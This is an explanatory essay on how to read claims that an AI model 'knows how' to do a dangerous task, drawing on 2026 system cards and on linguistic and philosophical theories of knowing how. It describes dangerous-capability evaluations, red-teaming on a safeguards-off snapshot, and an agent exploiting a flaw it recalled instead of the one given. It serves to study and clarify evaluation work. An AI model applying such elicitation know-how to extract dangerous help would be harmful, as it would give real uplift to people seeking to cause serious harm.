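# What it means to say that an AI model knows how to do something dangerous

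## What a report claims when it says a model knows how

Someone who knows one pasta recipe knows how to make pasta, even if she has never heard of the hundreds of others. Likewise, when evaluators report that "the model knows how to do T", where T is a dangerous task, they are claiming that it knows at least one way to do T. AI developers, outside evaluators and governments use this phrase and similar ones, such as "is capable of" and "could help someone to", and readers can misunderstand them in two opposite ways. Some may wrongly conclude that the model knows every way to do T. Others may read in the details that the evaluators saw one method, and wrongly assume that blocking it would remove the whole danger.

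A capability claim is a statement that a model can, cannot, knows how to or does not know how to do a given task. A method is a way of carrying out the task from start to finish. Two ways count as different methods if they differ in steps, materials or tools that matter for the decision at hand. Pasta recipes that differ only in the brand of salt are the same method for nearly every purpose. Making fresh egg dough is a different method from using a packet of dried spaghetti, at least if the question is whether the cook needs a rolling pin.

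In the simplest theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* discusses, a person knows how to do a task if there is at least one method that she knows is a way to do it, so one recipe is enough for the cook. On this one-method reading, the claim about T requires only one working method, while on an all-methods reading it requires every relevant one. The next section uses linguistics to explain when people mean each.

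### How evaluators test for dangerous capabilities

Much of the evidence for claims that a model knows how to do something dangerous comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) distinguishes these from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, focuses on what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. It considers a skill dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a believable path to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment, for example, still leaves a person needing centrifuges.

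Which constraints are real depends on who is trying to cause harm and how. Evaluators set this out in a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, with what resources and by which methods. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed common framework for these tests, includes the threat model in its definition of a dangerous capability. That seems right, since the same correct answer may help a novice but not a state laboratory. Many evaluators want to measure uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a task with the model than they would be without it.

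Developers publish a model's test results and risks in a model report, which they also call a system card or model card. Two large ones appeared in the first week of September 2026: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both developers used question sets, tasks for agents, expert red-teaming and trials with human participants.

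A question set works like an exam. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions that virologists had written about laboratory troubleshooting. For each one, the model had to pick every true statement from a short list and no false ones. Astra scored about 56 per cent, and OpenAI puts a strong expert (one at the 80th percentile) at about 31 per cent. This shows that Astra has a lot of specialist knowledge. It does not show that Astra could lay out a method from start to finish, because the model was choosing among statements that somebody else had written.

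Agent tasks come closer to the real activity. Evaluators give the model tools and a goal, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and let it work through many steps by itself. Cybersecurity is unusually convenient for this kind of test because a program can check whether the attack works.

When no program can check the answer, developers use red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker, work with the model at length and judge how much it helped them. Anthropic had its experts rate uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The panels were so small that the ratings depend a good deal on who was on them.

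Human trials measure uplift most directly, by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. CSIS cites two such trials in biology, with different results. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the physical work, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. The second trial used models from mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed. Writing a protocol and carrying one out are different tasks, so both results can be true.

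All of these tests depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and number of attempts that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Refusals can affect the results considerably, because a model that declines dangerous requests will also decline them from evaluators. Anthropic therefore ran its red-teaming and some other tests on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the safeguards. On one set of 60 questions, OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised Astra's score from 63 per cent to 90, above the expert baseline of 80. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, left refused questions out of the count on its own tests. Each choice has some merit, but whether Astra "beats the experts" on those 60 questions depends entirely on how one treats the refusals. OpenAI adds that its evaluations give only "a lower bound" on what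 the model could do, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more.

### Who acts on the claims

Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels at which they have said they will add safeguards or restrict a model. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry is "meaningful assistance" to novices in creating known severe threats. Anthropic's nearest counterpart, CB-1, concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background.

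Developers decide how to release and protect a model based on how they classify its capabilities, and they can classify it without settling whether it has a given capability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which neither asserted nor denied that the model had them. By the start of September OpenAI was saying that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it therefore planned to open the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers first. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as an earlier model, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". With that wording, Anthropic commits to a precaution but leaves open whether the model has the capabilities.

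Governments read these documents too. Anthropic describes a compliance framework meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Musheno, writing for CSIS, goes further and recommends that agencies buying frontier systems require repeated evaluations. Few of these readers sat in on the tests, so they have to rely on the developer's wording. What they need from it depends on the decision they are making, as a later section shows.

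### What a capability claim leaves open

A complete capability claim would specify seven things: which model with which safeguards, which task, which methods, how much of a method, how reliably, for which user, and on what evidence. Few sentences specify all seven, which causes problems when readers guess at what is missing.

The phrase "the model" can also be ambiguous. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model in the sense that they have identical weights, the numbers that training produces. But Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the general public with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users with looser safeguards. A claim about what Mythos 5.1 can do may therefore not hold for what the public can get Fable 5.1 to do.

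A single document can describe the task in different ways. Anthropic's summary describes CB-1 as help to "synthesize a known weapon", while the full definition covers helping people to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model that can help with synthesis but not deployment might therefore fit the summary but not the definition.

Breadth is how many of the relevant methods a model knows, and developers seldom mention it. Anthropic does in one place, where it defines two levels of concern for a test. The lower level requires success "on at least one method" and the higher requires success "on all methods". Elsewhere in the same document, both experts and generalists reported that the model kept arriving at the same design however they prompted it, so many sessions may yield evidence about only one method.

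A case from OpenAI shows how a test can credit a method that nobody asked about. The evaluators handed Astra a known software flaw and asked for a working attack. Astra failed with that flaw, recalled a different one from memory, and succeeded through it. Someone who wants to know whether the model can break into the software should count this as a success. Someone who wants to know whether it can exploit that particular flaw should not. (OpenAI itself treats the episode as a sign that familiarity with old flaws may have inflated the scores.)

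Depth is how much of a single method a model knows, from one step to the whole. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought it proper to say that a person knows "in part" how to do something. The red-teaming experts at Anthropic likewise rated the feasibility of whole plans on a scale from critical gaps across several steps to a credible path from end to end. If a report says only that a model "knows how," the reader can't tell where on such a scale the model falls.

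Reliability is easy to overlook because a percentage score seems to measure it already. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of 41 known software flaws, but OpenAI made five attempts at each flaw and gave full marks if one fully succeeded. The model could therefore have failed four times out of five on every flaw, or never failed at all, and received the same score. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability more strictly, as a stable pattern of performance over many similar test items. A single failure might come from an unlucky answer, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answers, so it is not enough to show that the model lacks a capability, and a single success calls for the same caution.

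The same answer can give an expert a working method but leave a novice with one that fails, because people differ in which errors they can fix. The red-teamers Anthropic recruited found that Mythos 5.1 presented optimistic plans and readily revised them when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

Developers can state what their evidence shows more or less firmly, even within a few pages. Anthropic writes that its new model "has CB-1 capabilities", which is a verdict; that the results support the assessment that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold, which is a possibility; and that the company has "conservatively treated" earlier models with the same designation as having those capabilities, which is a precaution. A journalist could quote any one of these accurately, and readers would get a different idea of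 how certain Anthropic is depending on which one was chosen.

Two phrases from September 2026 leave much open. According to Anthropic's summary, the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that "with the right tools and access", Astra can work without step-by-step human guidance to discover previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and devise "new ways to exploit them".

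| What a claim has to fix | "…synthesize a known weapon" | "With the right tools and access…" |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Safeguards on or off: unsaid | Astra; safeguards on or off: unsaid |
| Task | Synthesis | Finding flaws and exploiting them |
| Methods | Unsaid | "New ways", number unsaid |
| How much of a method | "Help" could be one step or the whole | From finding the flaw to exploiting it |
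| Reliability | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| User | Someone with a basic technical background | No step-by-step guide; who supplies the tools and access is unsaid |
| Evidence | Unsaid | Unsaid |

Even "a known weapon" is ambiguous, since it could mean at least one known weapon or any known weapon. The surrounding documents give several of these missing details at length, but people repeat the phrases without them.

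An inability claim, which says that a model does not know how to do a task or is not able to do it, has the same gaps. Developers often make a softer version of this claim. In June 2026 Anthropic judged, with stated uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gives "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. "Limited" could mean that the model knows few methods, knows only parts of them, rarely succeeds, or helps few people, and a defender would prepare differently for each.

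### Task T

An invented example helps keep these differences clear. Suppose specialists know five working methods for task T, labeled A to E. Evaluators give a model the same request in 200 separate attempts, asking how to do T without naming a method, and the specialists grade each answer.

| What the model gave | Attempts out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Method B, complete | 170 |
| Method D, with an essential step missing | 25 |
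| A confident account of something that does not work | 4 |
| Method A, complete | 1 |
| Method C | 0 |
| Method E | 0 |

The case is fictional, and later sections use the same numbers. The model gave a complete working method in 171 of the 200 attempts, or 85.5 per cent, so "the model knows how to do T" is true on the one-method reading. But it gave only two of the five methods in full, and one of those only once. Someone who read a handful of the answers would probably have seen B several times, perhaps D with its gap, and nothing else. The model never produced C or E, but nobody had asked for them by name.

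## Knowing one method and knowing every method

The sentence "the model knows how to do T" contains the question of how someone could do T. For the invented task T, that question has five correct answers, and the model gave two of them in full. Whether the sentence is true therefore depends on how many correct answers the model needs to know. Linguists have argued about this for half a century, mostly using everyday examples, but much of what they found also applies to model reports.

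### "Knows how" as knowing an answer

"Mary knows how to make pasta" resembles "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" and "Mary knows who came to the party" because a question follows "knows" in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that starts from this likeness. Mary knows where to find a newspaper if she knows some fact that answers the question of where she could find one. If "how" sentences work the same way, she knows how to make pasta if she knows some fact that answers the question of how she could make it, such as that following a certain recipe is one way.

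Some philosophers reject the likeness. John Bengson and Marc Moffett hold that "how to make pasta" stands for a way of making pasta, so that Mary knows the way somewhat as she might know Paris. Critics of such views point to sentences like "Mark knows how to do what?", which are hard to explain unless "how to" introduces a question. For counting methods the dispute matters little, because someone who "knows a way to do T" may also know one way or many. (Whether a knower must be able to do the thing herself is a separate dispute, which a later section takes up.)

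How complete Mary's answer must be seems to depend on who is asking. Moyer and Syrett, in *(Non-)exhaustivity in embedded questions*, imagine a tourist who asks her where to find an Italian newspaper. The tourist needs only one nearby shop that is open. An economist studying the local newspaper market could ask the same question and need every shop. Linguists call the tourist's kind of answer "mention-some" and the economist's "mention-all". With "how", these become the one-method and all-methods readings.

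The all-methods reading has a weak and a strong form. Below, W(m) means that method m works, and K[…] means that the subject knows what is in the brackets. ∃m means "there is a method m such that", and ∀m means "for every candidate method m". The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| Reading | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| One-method | There is a working method that the subject knows to work | ∃m (W(m) ∧ K[W(m)]) |
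| All-methods, weak | The subject knows of every working method that it works | ∀m (W(m) → K[W(m)]) |
| All-methods, strong | The same, and the subject also knows of every candidate that does not work that it does not | ∀m (W(m) → K[W(m)]) ∧ ∀m (¬W(m) → K[¬W(m)]) |

Assume for now that the model in the example knows a method if it gave that method in full at least once. (Whether one success in 200 attempts is enough is a question about testing.) The one-method reading is then true, since B alone satisfies it. The weak all-methods reading requires the model to know all five methods. The evaluators saw it give only A and B in full, so they have no grounds for asserting that reading.

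The 200 attempts hardly tested the ability that the strong reading requires, because a model told to give a method has little occasion to reject one. To find out whether it can tell working methods from bogus ones, evaluators would have to show it both kinds and ask which ones work. OpenAI's virology questions have this form, although they were not about whole methods. The four confident accounts of something that does not work are at least a bad sign.

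Under these definitions, if a task has no working method, the weak all-methods reading is true of everybody, because there is nothing to know. Knowing every method therefore implies knowing one only when at least one exists. This could matter for a threat model that includes a harm nobody has yet found a way to cause, because the claim "the model knows every working method" would be true but uninformative.

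The other difficulty is deciding which candidate methods belong on the list. Schroeder (2011), in *showing how to derive knowing how*, discusses a parallel problem for "knows which students are coming". The linguist Lauri Karttunen considered requiring a person to know whether each student is coming, but found this too strong because it would demand knowledge about students everywhere. One solution is to require only that she know that these students, and no others, are coming. Another, which Schroeder thinks natural, is to include only the students who matter in the conversation. Evaluators can similarly limit their list by deciding in advance which bogus methods a model should recognize as bogus.

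### Getting from "all" to "one"

The one-method reading is easy to write down, but it is harder to explain how an ordinary English sentence comes to have it. Attempts to explain this led to a distinction that matters for evaluations.

The semantics that Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof developed in the 1980s treats a question as a function that takes a possible state of the world and returns the complete true answer to the question in that state. For the question of how to do task T, it returns the proposition that methods A, B, C, D and E work and no others do. If C did not work, it would return a different proposition. On this view, to know how to do T is to know the proposition the function returns for the actual world.

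This has the advantage that "knows" means the same thing before a question as before a plain statement. *Knowing How To Do Semantics* (Sequeira 2016) gives the example of a person who knows both how to roll a cigarette and that cigarettes are bad for his lungs. A single "knows" applies to both parts, which would be odd if the word had two meanings. The drawback is that every question gets a strong form of the all-methods reading, so a cook who knows only one recipe would not know how to make pasta.

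Groenendijk and Stokhof first tried to solve this by treating a mention-some answer as a partial answer. The notes to Linglib, a software library that formalizes linguistic theories so that a computer can check them, explain why this fails. A proposition is a partial answer if it is compatible with at least one of the possible complete answers but does not settle which of them is right. "In the study" is a partial answer to "Where is a pen?", as it should be. But "not in the drawer" is one too, and a person who knows only that the drawer contains no pens does not know where to find a pen. By this definition, a model would know how to do T if it knew only that one bogus method fails. As Linglib states it, the definition even counts propositions that are true whatever happens as partial answers.

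They therefore introduced a special rule for forming mention-some questions. The rule picks out something that has the relevant property and applies the main verb to the question of whether that thing has it. With "knows" as the main verb, John knows who has a pen if someone has a pen and John knows that this person has one. Replacing people with methods gives the one-method formula in the table.

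The rule does not apply after every verb. According to the notes in Linglib, "depends", "matter" and "determine" block the mention-some reading because they require the complete answer. For example, if "the safeguards we need depend on how people can do T", knowing one method is not enough to settle which safeguards we need, since a second method might call for different ones. Someone who writes that sentence needs the full list of methods, even if the next sentence says only that the model "knows how".

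Groenendijk and Stokhof did not discuss "how" questions. The philosopher Jason Stanley extended their approach to "how" in his book *Know How* (2011), but Sequeira notes that he worked from their 1982 paper, not the 1984 dissertation that the special rule comes from. To get a mention-some reading, Stanley instead kept a single true answer and replaced "all and only" in its content with "some". On his version, to know how to do T is, roughly, to know, of the methods that actually work, that at least one of them works.

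Schroeder objects that Stanley's version puts the word "some" in the wrong place. Someone who knows that all five methods work knows of each one that it works, but a person can know that some of the five work without knowing of any particular one that it does. In symbols, Stanley's version gives K[∃m W(m)], with m limited to the methods that actually work, while the one-method reading needs ∃m K[W(m)].

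Schroeder illustrates the gap with a four-year-old called Carlie. A magician invites her on stage and offers her a lollipop if she guesses which of his hands holds a penny. She believes that only one hand does, but both do, so either guess would win. Carlie knows that one of the two guesses will get her the lollipop, which is all that Stanley's formula requires. Yet it seems wrong to say that she knows how to get it.

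A second case seems to support the opposite conclusion. A hotel guest knows that turning his key either left or right will open his door, and believes that only one direction works, though in fact both do. He is in the same position as Carlie with regard to each direction, but hardly anyone would deny that he knows how to open his door. According to Schroeder, this is because the guest has a further method that he knows will work, which is to turn the key one way, try the knob and, if the door stays shut, turn the key the other way. Carlie has no such method because she gets only one guess.

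Evaluators can run into the same difference. Suppose a model's answer is that exactly one of B and C works, but the model cannot identify which. If a user can try B, see whether it worked and go on to C with little loss, the answer in effect provides a method, which is to try both. If a failed attempt uses up the materials or exposes the user, the answer provides only a guess. Whether such an answer counts as knowing how therefore depends on the consequences of a failed attempt, which the threat model should include.

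Schroeder repairs the theory by letting the function return a set of true answers instead of a single one. For task T on the one-method reading, the set contains "A works", "B works" and so on up to E, and knowing how means knowing at least one of them. For a mention-all question, the set has one member, the complete answer that Groenendijk and Stokhof started with. Schroeder says more work is needed to build this into a full grammar, but it gives the right result for Carlie. It also gives the same truth conditions for "knows how" as the special rule from 1984, so it seems that Stanley's difficulty came from the version of the theory he borrowed, not from the idea that know-how is knowledge of an answer.

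We still need to explain when a sentence gets one reading and when it gets the other. Stanley attributes the difference to grammar and says that infinitives such as "how to" and "where to" get the "some" reading. According to Sequeira, Craige Roberts thinks that there is only the all-methods reading and that context narrows the list of relevant methods, sometimes to one. Stanley replies that if context alone explained the difference, the "some" reading would not cluster around particular constructions as it does.

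Jonathan Ginzburg drops the contrast between knowing one answer and knowing every answer, and asks whether an answer resolves the question for the person who asked it. He imagines a linguist and a politician each asking the director of a linguistics conference who attended the talks. A list of names would probably satisfy neither of them. The linguist wants to know which specialties were there, and the politician would be happy with "some linguists and psychologists". If Ginzburg is right, counting correct answers isn't enough, because the right level of detail depends on who is asking.

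### What people accept

These theories make different predictions about what ordinary speakers will accept. Moyer and Syrett, linguists at Rutgers University, tested the predictions in two experiments.

They recruited 232 undergraduates for the first experiment and dropped 14 who were not native speakers of English. The students read short stories and judged whether a report about one of the characters was right. In one story, places A, B, C and D serve cappuccinos and E and F do not. Jane asks Mary where to get one, Mary answers "D", and Jane reports that "Mary knows where to find cappuccinos". They varied the verb ("know" or "predict"), the question word ("who" or "where") and the grammar of the question (an infinitive such as "where to find", or a full clause such as "who came to the party"). They also varied whether Mary gave all the correct answers, only some of them, all of them plus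 a false one, or only false ones.

The students consistently accepted reports about people who had given every correct answer. When the person had given only some, the infinitive made the biggest difference, and students accepted reports with "where to find" far more often than reports with a full clause. But they still accepted the full-clause reports about 65 per cent of the time, according to Moyer and Syrett's companion paper on the same experiment, *Contextual, Lexical and Structural Factors Licensing Mention-Some Embedded Questions*. That rate is a problem for any theory on which full clauses rule out the mention-some reading.

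The second experiment changed what the questioner wanted. The researchers recruited 318 people online and excluded 12. In a high-stakes story, a dangerous virus has contaminated oysters. Five restaurants have bought between one and ten crates each from the affected area, and a sixth has bought none. A county supervisor asks his inspectors where to check. In a low-stakes story, a newcomer to Minneapolis asks her classmates where to go for coffee, and a guidebook rates the cafés from ten stars down to none. Participants saw three replies at a time and ticked everyone they thought "knows where" to look or go.

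The questioner's goal changed the result. For coffee, people were more willing to credit a classmate who named only the best café than one who listed all of them. For the oysters, they were more willing to credit an inspector who named all five restaurants than one who named only the biggest buyer. An inspector who named the two biggest buyers got about as much credit as one who gave the full list. In both settings, people gave less credit for naming the worst cafés or the smallest buyers than for naming the best or biggest ones. A smaller version of the experiment in the companion paper, with 114 recruits, also found that the full list did better when the stakes were high and the single best answer did better when they were low.

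These results may not apply to model reports. The experiments used "who" and "where" but never "how". The full list of cafés included one with a single star, so some participants may have marked the list down because it gave bad advice, not because it was too complete. Participants could also see exactly what each answer left out because they had the full list in front of them, which readers of a model report usually don't.

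It is also unclear whether the stakes themselves produced the result. Moyer and Syrett point out that a person in a high-stakes situation may need only one answer, for instance when time is short. In their stories, the supervisor needed every restaurant because his job was to find all the oysters. Readers of the sentence "the model knows how to do T" can differ in the same way. An official deciding whether the model is worth worrying about faces a decision at least as serious as the supervisor's, but one working method is enough to settle it. An engineer who has to stop the model from helping anyone do T needs to know every method, as the supervisor needed every restaurant, because any method she misses can still be used.

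The evaluator who wrote the sentence probably meant something closer to the official's reading. If the evaluator was testing whether the model crosses a capability threshold, one complete method may have been enough, and "knows how" was the natural way to say so. The engineer reads the same words with a different goal. If she assumes the report's examples cover every method, she might block B and the incomplete D but leave A open, even though the evaluator wrote nothing false.

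### What "does not know how" rules out

Negation reverses which reading is stronger. On the one-method reading, "the model does not know how to do T" means that it knows no working method. On the all-methods reading, the same sentence means only that it does not know all of the working methods, which would be true of a model that knew four of the five.

A developer that publishes a claim that its model does not know how to do something dangerous presumably wants readers to understand that the model knows no method of doing it, and most readers will. But a writer who takes "knows how" to mean "knows every method" could say the same of a quite dangerous model and be strictly correct, as long as there was one method the model didn't know.

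A third possibility is what linguists call homogeneity, an idea they developed for plural nouns. "The children are asleep" is true if all of them are asleep, and "The children are not asleep" sounds true only if none of them are, so neither sentence seems right when half of them are asleep. Extended to questions, the idea is that a sentence saying someone knows the answer is true if she knows all the correct answers, false if she knows none, and neither true nor false in between. This fits some sentences well. If five people came to the party and Mary knows about two of them, many speakers would be equally reluctant to say that she knows who came and that she does not.

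We can compare the accounts using a model that knows only methods A and B. A model could know any of 32 combinations of the five methods, from none to all five, and the last column shows how each account classifies them.

| Account | "Knows how to do T" | "Does not know how to do T" | "Knows how" over all 32 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-method | True | False | True in 31, false in 1 |
| All-methods (weak) | False | True | True in 1, false in 31 |
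| Homogeneity | Neither | Neither | True in 1, false in 1, neither in 30 |

The one-method account fits ordinary judgment best for "how to" sentences. If a model gives a complete working method for T in 171 of 200 attempts, the claim that it does not know how to do T is plainly false, whereas homogeneity predicts that the claim is borderline.

But the homogeneity account is probably right about the sentence "the model knows the methods for T", which contains a plural noun. If a model knows two methods out of five, both this sentence and its negation are misleading. A writer who replaces "how to do T" with "the methods for T" to avoid repetition accidentally changes the claim.

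The one-method and homogeneity accounts do agree that "does not know how" is true only when the model knows none of the methods. Both accounts therefore give readers good reason to take an inability claim in that sense, and an evaluator who means something weaker should say "does not know every way to do T". The stronger claim is also much harder to support. Even if all 200 answers in task T had been useless, the evaluators would have learned little about methods C and E, because nobody had asked for them by name.

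### One working method among several bogus ones

A subject may have wrong answers as well as correct ones. Suppose Mary names a café that serves cappuccinos and, just as confidently, three that closed years ago. Does she know where to find a cappuccino?

Under the one-method formula, Mary knows where to find cappuccinos if she knows that one café serves them, whatever else she believes, even about the closed cafés. Many linguists find this too generous because they think false answers can count against a claim to know. Theories differ on whether a subject must know that the false answers are false, as the strong all-methods reading requires, or must merely not believe them.

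Roelofsen, Theiler and Aloni (2015) argue that a single scale with mention-some, weak and strong as its three points cannot properly describe this sensitivity to false answers, so they replace it with two independent choices. Their analysis starts from a property, here that of being a way to do T, and turns it into a question. The first choice, made at this step, is whether the question is exhaustive, so that an answer must also settle which candidates fail. The second, made when the question goes under a verb such as "knows", is whether the answer must be complete, so that it must cover every candidate that works.

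The one-method reading requires neither completeness nor exhaustivity. The weak all-methods reading requires only completeness, and the strong one requires exhaustivity. A further condition, a ban on false beliefs, can apply even to the one-method reading. The model must then know of at least one method that it works, and must not believe that any bogus method works.

Experiments suggest that false answers make people less willing to say that someone knows something, but don't always stop them from saying it. Moyer and Syrett report that in earlier studies by other researchers, people often refused to credit someone with knowledge if she gave the correct answers along with a false one, but less often than if all her answers were false. In Moyer and Syrett's own first experiment, people accepted such mixed answers more with "where" than with "who". These mixed answers always included every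 correct item, however, so the experiment did not cover the harder case of someone who gives a single working method among several bogus ones.

Four of the model's 200 answers on task T confidently described something that does not work. If each of those answers expressed a belief, and one bogus belief were enough to defeat a claim to know how, the model would not know how to do T. That condition seems much too strict. A cook who makes good spaghetti every night may also be convinced of some recipe that would never work, and we would still say that she knows how to make pasta. The condition also assumes that the subject either believes a thing or does not, which fits a model poorly when it gives B in 170 attempts and something bogus in four.

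A second model might always give the same five methods when someone asks how to do T. One of them is B, the other four are bogus, and it presents all five with equal confidence. It seems natural to deny that this model knows how to do T. One reason is the ban on false beliefs. Another is that nothing in the model's answers sets B apart from the other four, so if it is right about B, this looks like luck rather than knowledge.

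Still, how much the second model helps depends on the user, for the same reason as in the hotel. Someone who picks one of the five methods at random has a 20 per cent chance of picking B. Someone who can try them one after another, and can tell when one has worked, will need three attempts on average and never more than five. An expert may spot B at once. An evaluator who reported that this model "does not know how to do T" because most of its answers were wrong would be falsely reassuring readers about the expert and the person who can test each method.

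An evaluator can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Say T has five working methods, and the second model, when asked for every method it knows, lists five, of which only one works. An evaluator who counted the entries without checking each one would credit the model with knowing all five working methods.

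## Knowing a whole method, part of one, or only that one exists

Counting the methods a model knows works only if the model either knows each method or does not. In 25 of the 200 attempts at task T, the model described method D with an essential step missing, so it knew something about D, but a count of known methods can't include partial knowledge. A model that knows something about more methods also doesn't necessarily know any of them completely. One model might know only B, but from start to finish, while another might know the opening steps of all five methods and be unable to finish any of them.

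The least depth a model could have is to know that some method exists without knowing any part of it.

### Knowing that there is a way

Carlie, the four-year-old at the magic show, was in much the same position. She knew that one of her two guesses would win the lollipop, but she didn't know which one. Philosophers call this de dicto knowledge (Latin for "about what is said"), and they call the cook's knowledge of her recipe de re ("about the thing"). In the formulas below, φ(x) means that x is a way to reach the goal, and K means that the subject knows the statement after it to be true.

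| Kind of knowledge | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| De dicto | K∃xφ(x) | The subject knows that there is a way |
| De re | ∃xKφ(x) | There is a way that the subject knows to be one |

The de re formula is the one-method reading in slightly different notation. Fervari, Herzig and colleagues point out in *Strategically Knowing How* (2017) that it implies the de dicto formula, but the de dicto formula does not imply it.

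*A Logic of Knowing How* (Wang, 2015) shows why with the example of a patient whose symptom has two possible causes. The doctor has two treatments, which use the same two actions in opposite orders, and each treatment works for only one of the causes.

| Treatment | If the cause is 1 | If the cause is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action a, then action b | Cure | No cure |
| Action b, then action a | No cure | Cure |

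The doctor knows everything in this table except which column applies. Each column contains a cure, so she knows that some treatment would work. But neither row contains a cure in both columns, so there is no treatment that she knows would work. She can't try one and then the other, as the hotel guest did with his key, because the wrong treatment may kill the patient.

A language model could be in a similar state if its training data mentioned that specialists had done T but never explained how. It would correctly answer "yes" when asked whether T is possible. That answer might help an expert, who learns that a method is worth looking for, but a novice couldn't act on it. An evaluator who asks only whether a task is feasible therefore tests de dicto knowledge, and a correct answer is no evidence that the model knows how to do the task.

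### Plans that never fail

Wang bases his definition of knowing how on this contrast. He writes Kh(ψ, φ) for "the agent knows how to reach the goal φ given the starting condition ψ". The formula is true if there is a single sequence of actions that leads from every state where ψ holds to a state where φ holds, whatever the outcome of each action (the quantifier order is ∃∀∀). The plan cannot rely on luck, so each action must be possible in every state the earlier actions could have led to.

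Someone can meet this definition while knowing little about her situation. Wang imagines a person who knows that she is at one of several marked places on a map, but not which one. Moving right and then up leads to safety from all of them, so she knows how to reach safety without knowing where she is. Moving right twice does not count, because it works from only some of the places.

The definition also implies that someone who bought the winning lottery ticket did not know how to win the lottery, because she could not guarantee that her plan would work. Because the definition includes a starting condition ψ, a chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to make a cake. She knows how to make one given the ingredients.

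Wang's plans are fixed sequences of actions, which is a serious restriction. Fervari and colleagues describe a doctor who does not know whether her patient has an allergy. If he has none, pills will cure him and surgery is not an option. If he has the allergy, pills may do nothing but surgery will certainly work. No fixed treatment is certain to cure him, but if the doctor can test for the allergy and then choose, she knows how to cure him. Fervari and colleagues therefore replace sequences with strategies, in which the agent's next action can depend on what she has found out. To know how to reach a goal, the agent must know that her strategy will reach it and will end after finitely many steps. If the doctor loses access to the test, she knows only that some treatment would work.

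When evaluators grade a method that a model describes, they may find that the answer correctly lists every step of the normal procedure but omits what to do when a step goes differently from usual. If steps often go differently, the answer is missing part of the method.

Taken literally, neither definition fits a language model, because both require a plan that never fails, and Wang's logic leaves out probability. Few human cooks would meet them either. Evaluators have to replace "always" with a success rate, and readers need to know which rate they chose. The logic in Fervari and colleagues also implies that agents know whether they know how to do something. The model in task T confidently described something unworkable in four of its attempts, so nobody should expect it to have that insight. Asking a model how to do T is therefore a better test than asking whether it knows how.

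### Knowing how in part

Ryle thought that you can partly know how to do something but cannot have "partial knowledge of a fact or truth". He connected this with how people learn: someone can tell you a fact in a moment, but you pick up a procedure gradually. If he was right, knowing how to do T could not simply be knowing that B, or any other method, is a way to do T.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese replied in 2017 by distinguishing between knowing more or less of how to do something and knowing how to do it better or worse than someone else. Both kinds of degree also appear when the knowledge is clearly of facts. You can know in part who came to the party, and you can know a better answer than your neighbor does. An answer is made up of facts, each of which you either know or don't. You know the answer in part if you know at least one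 of those facts, and gradual learning may be a matter of coming to know more of them.

This is a fair answer to Ryle's argument, but it makes "knows in part" a very weak claim. Someone who knows only that pasta goes into boiling water knows in part how to make pasta. By that standard, nearly every language model knows in part how to do nearly every dangerous task that people have written about.

The comparison with the party also obscures what counts as part of an answer. The parts of the answer about the party are guests, but the parts of an answer about how to do T could be methods or steps. A model that knows two of five methods completely, A and B, knows part of the answer. A model that knows only half the steps of B also knows part of the answer, but unlike the first model, it can't give a user something that works.

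Pavese's distinction applies to method D. Suppose D has ten steps and the model's answer contains nine of them. Measured by parts, the model knows 90 per cent of D, but the quality of its answer depends on the tenth step. If a bread recipe leaves out the yeast, a baker will notice and add it, while a beginner will get a flat loaf. If the instructions for repairing an old clock leave out how to make the one gear that nobody sells, even a skilled repairer may be unable to continue. The missing step is essential in both cases, so we can't tell from the graders' label on D which kind of gap the model's answer has.

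Wang's starting condition makes the difference more exact. In both cases, the instructions show how to finish the job given that the user can supply the missing step. The baker can do this easily, but for the clock repairer it may be most of the job. Wang suggests that one person knows better how to swim than another if she can do it in a more hostile environment, because her knowledge then depends on weaker conditions. We can rank incomplete methods the same way, by how much they require of the user. An answer missing three obvious steps may then be better than one missing a single hard step.

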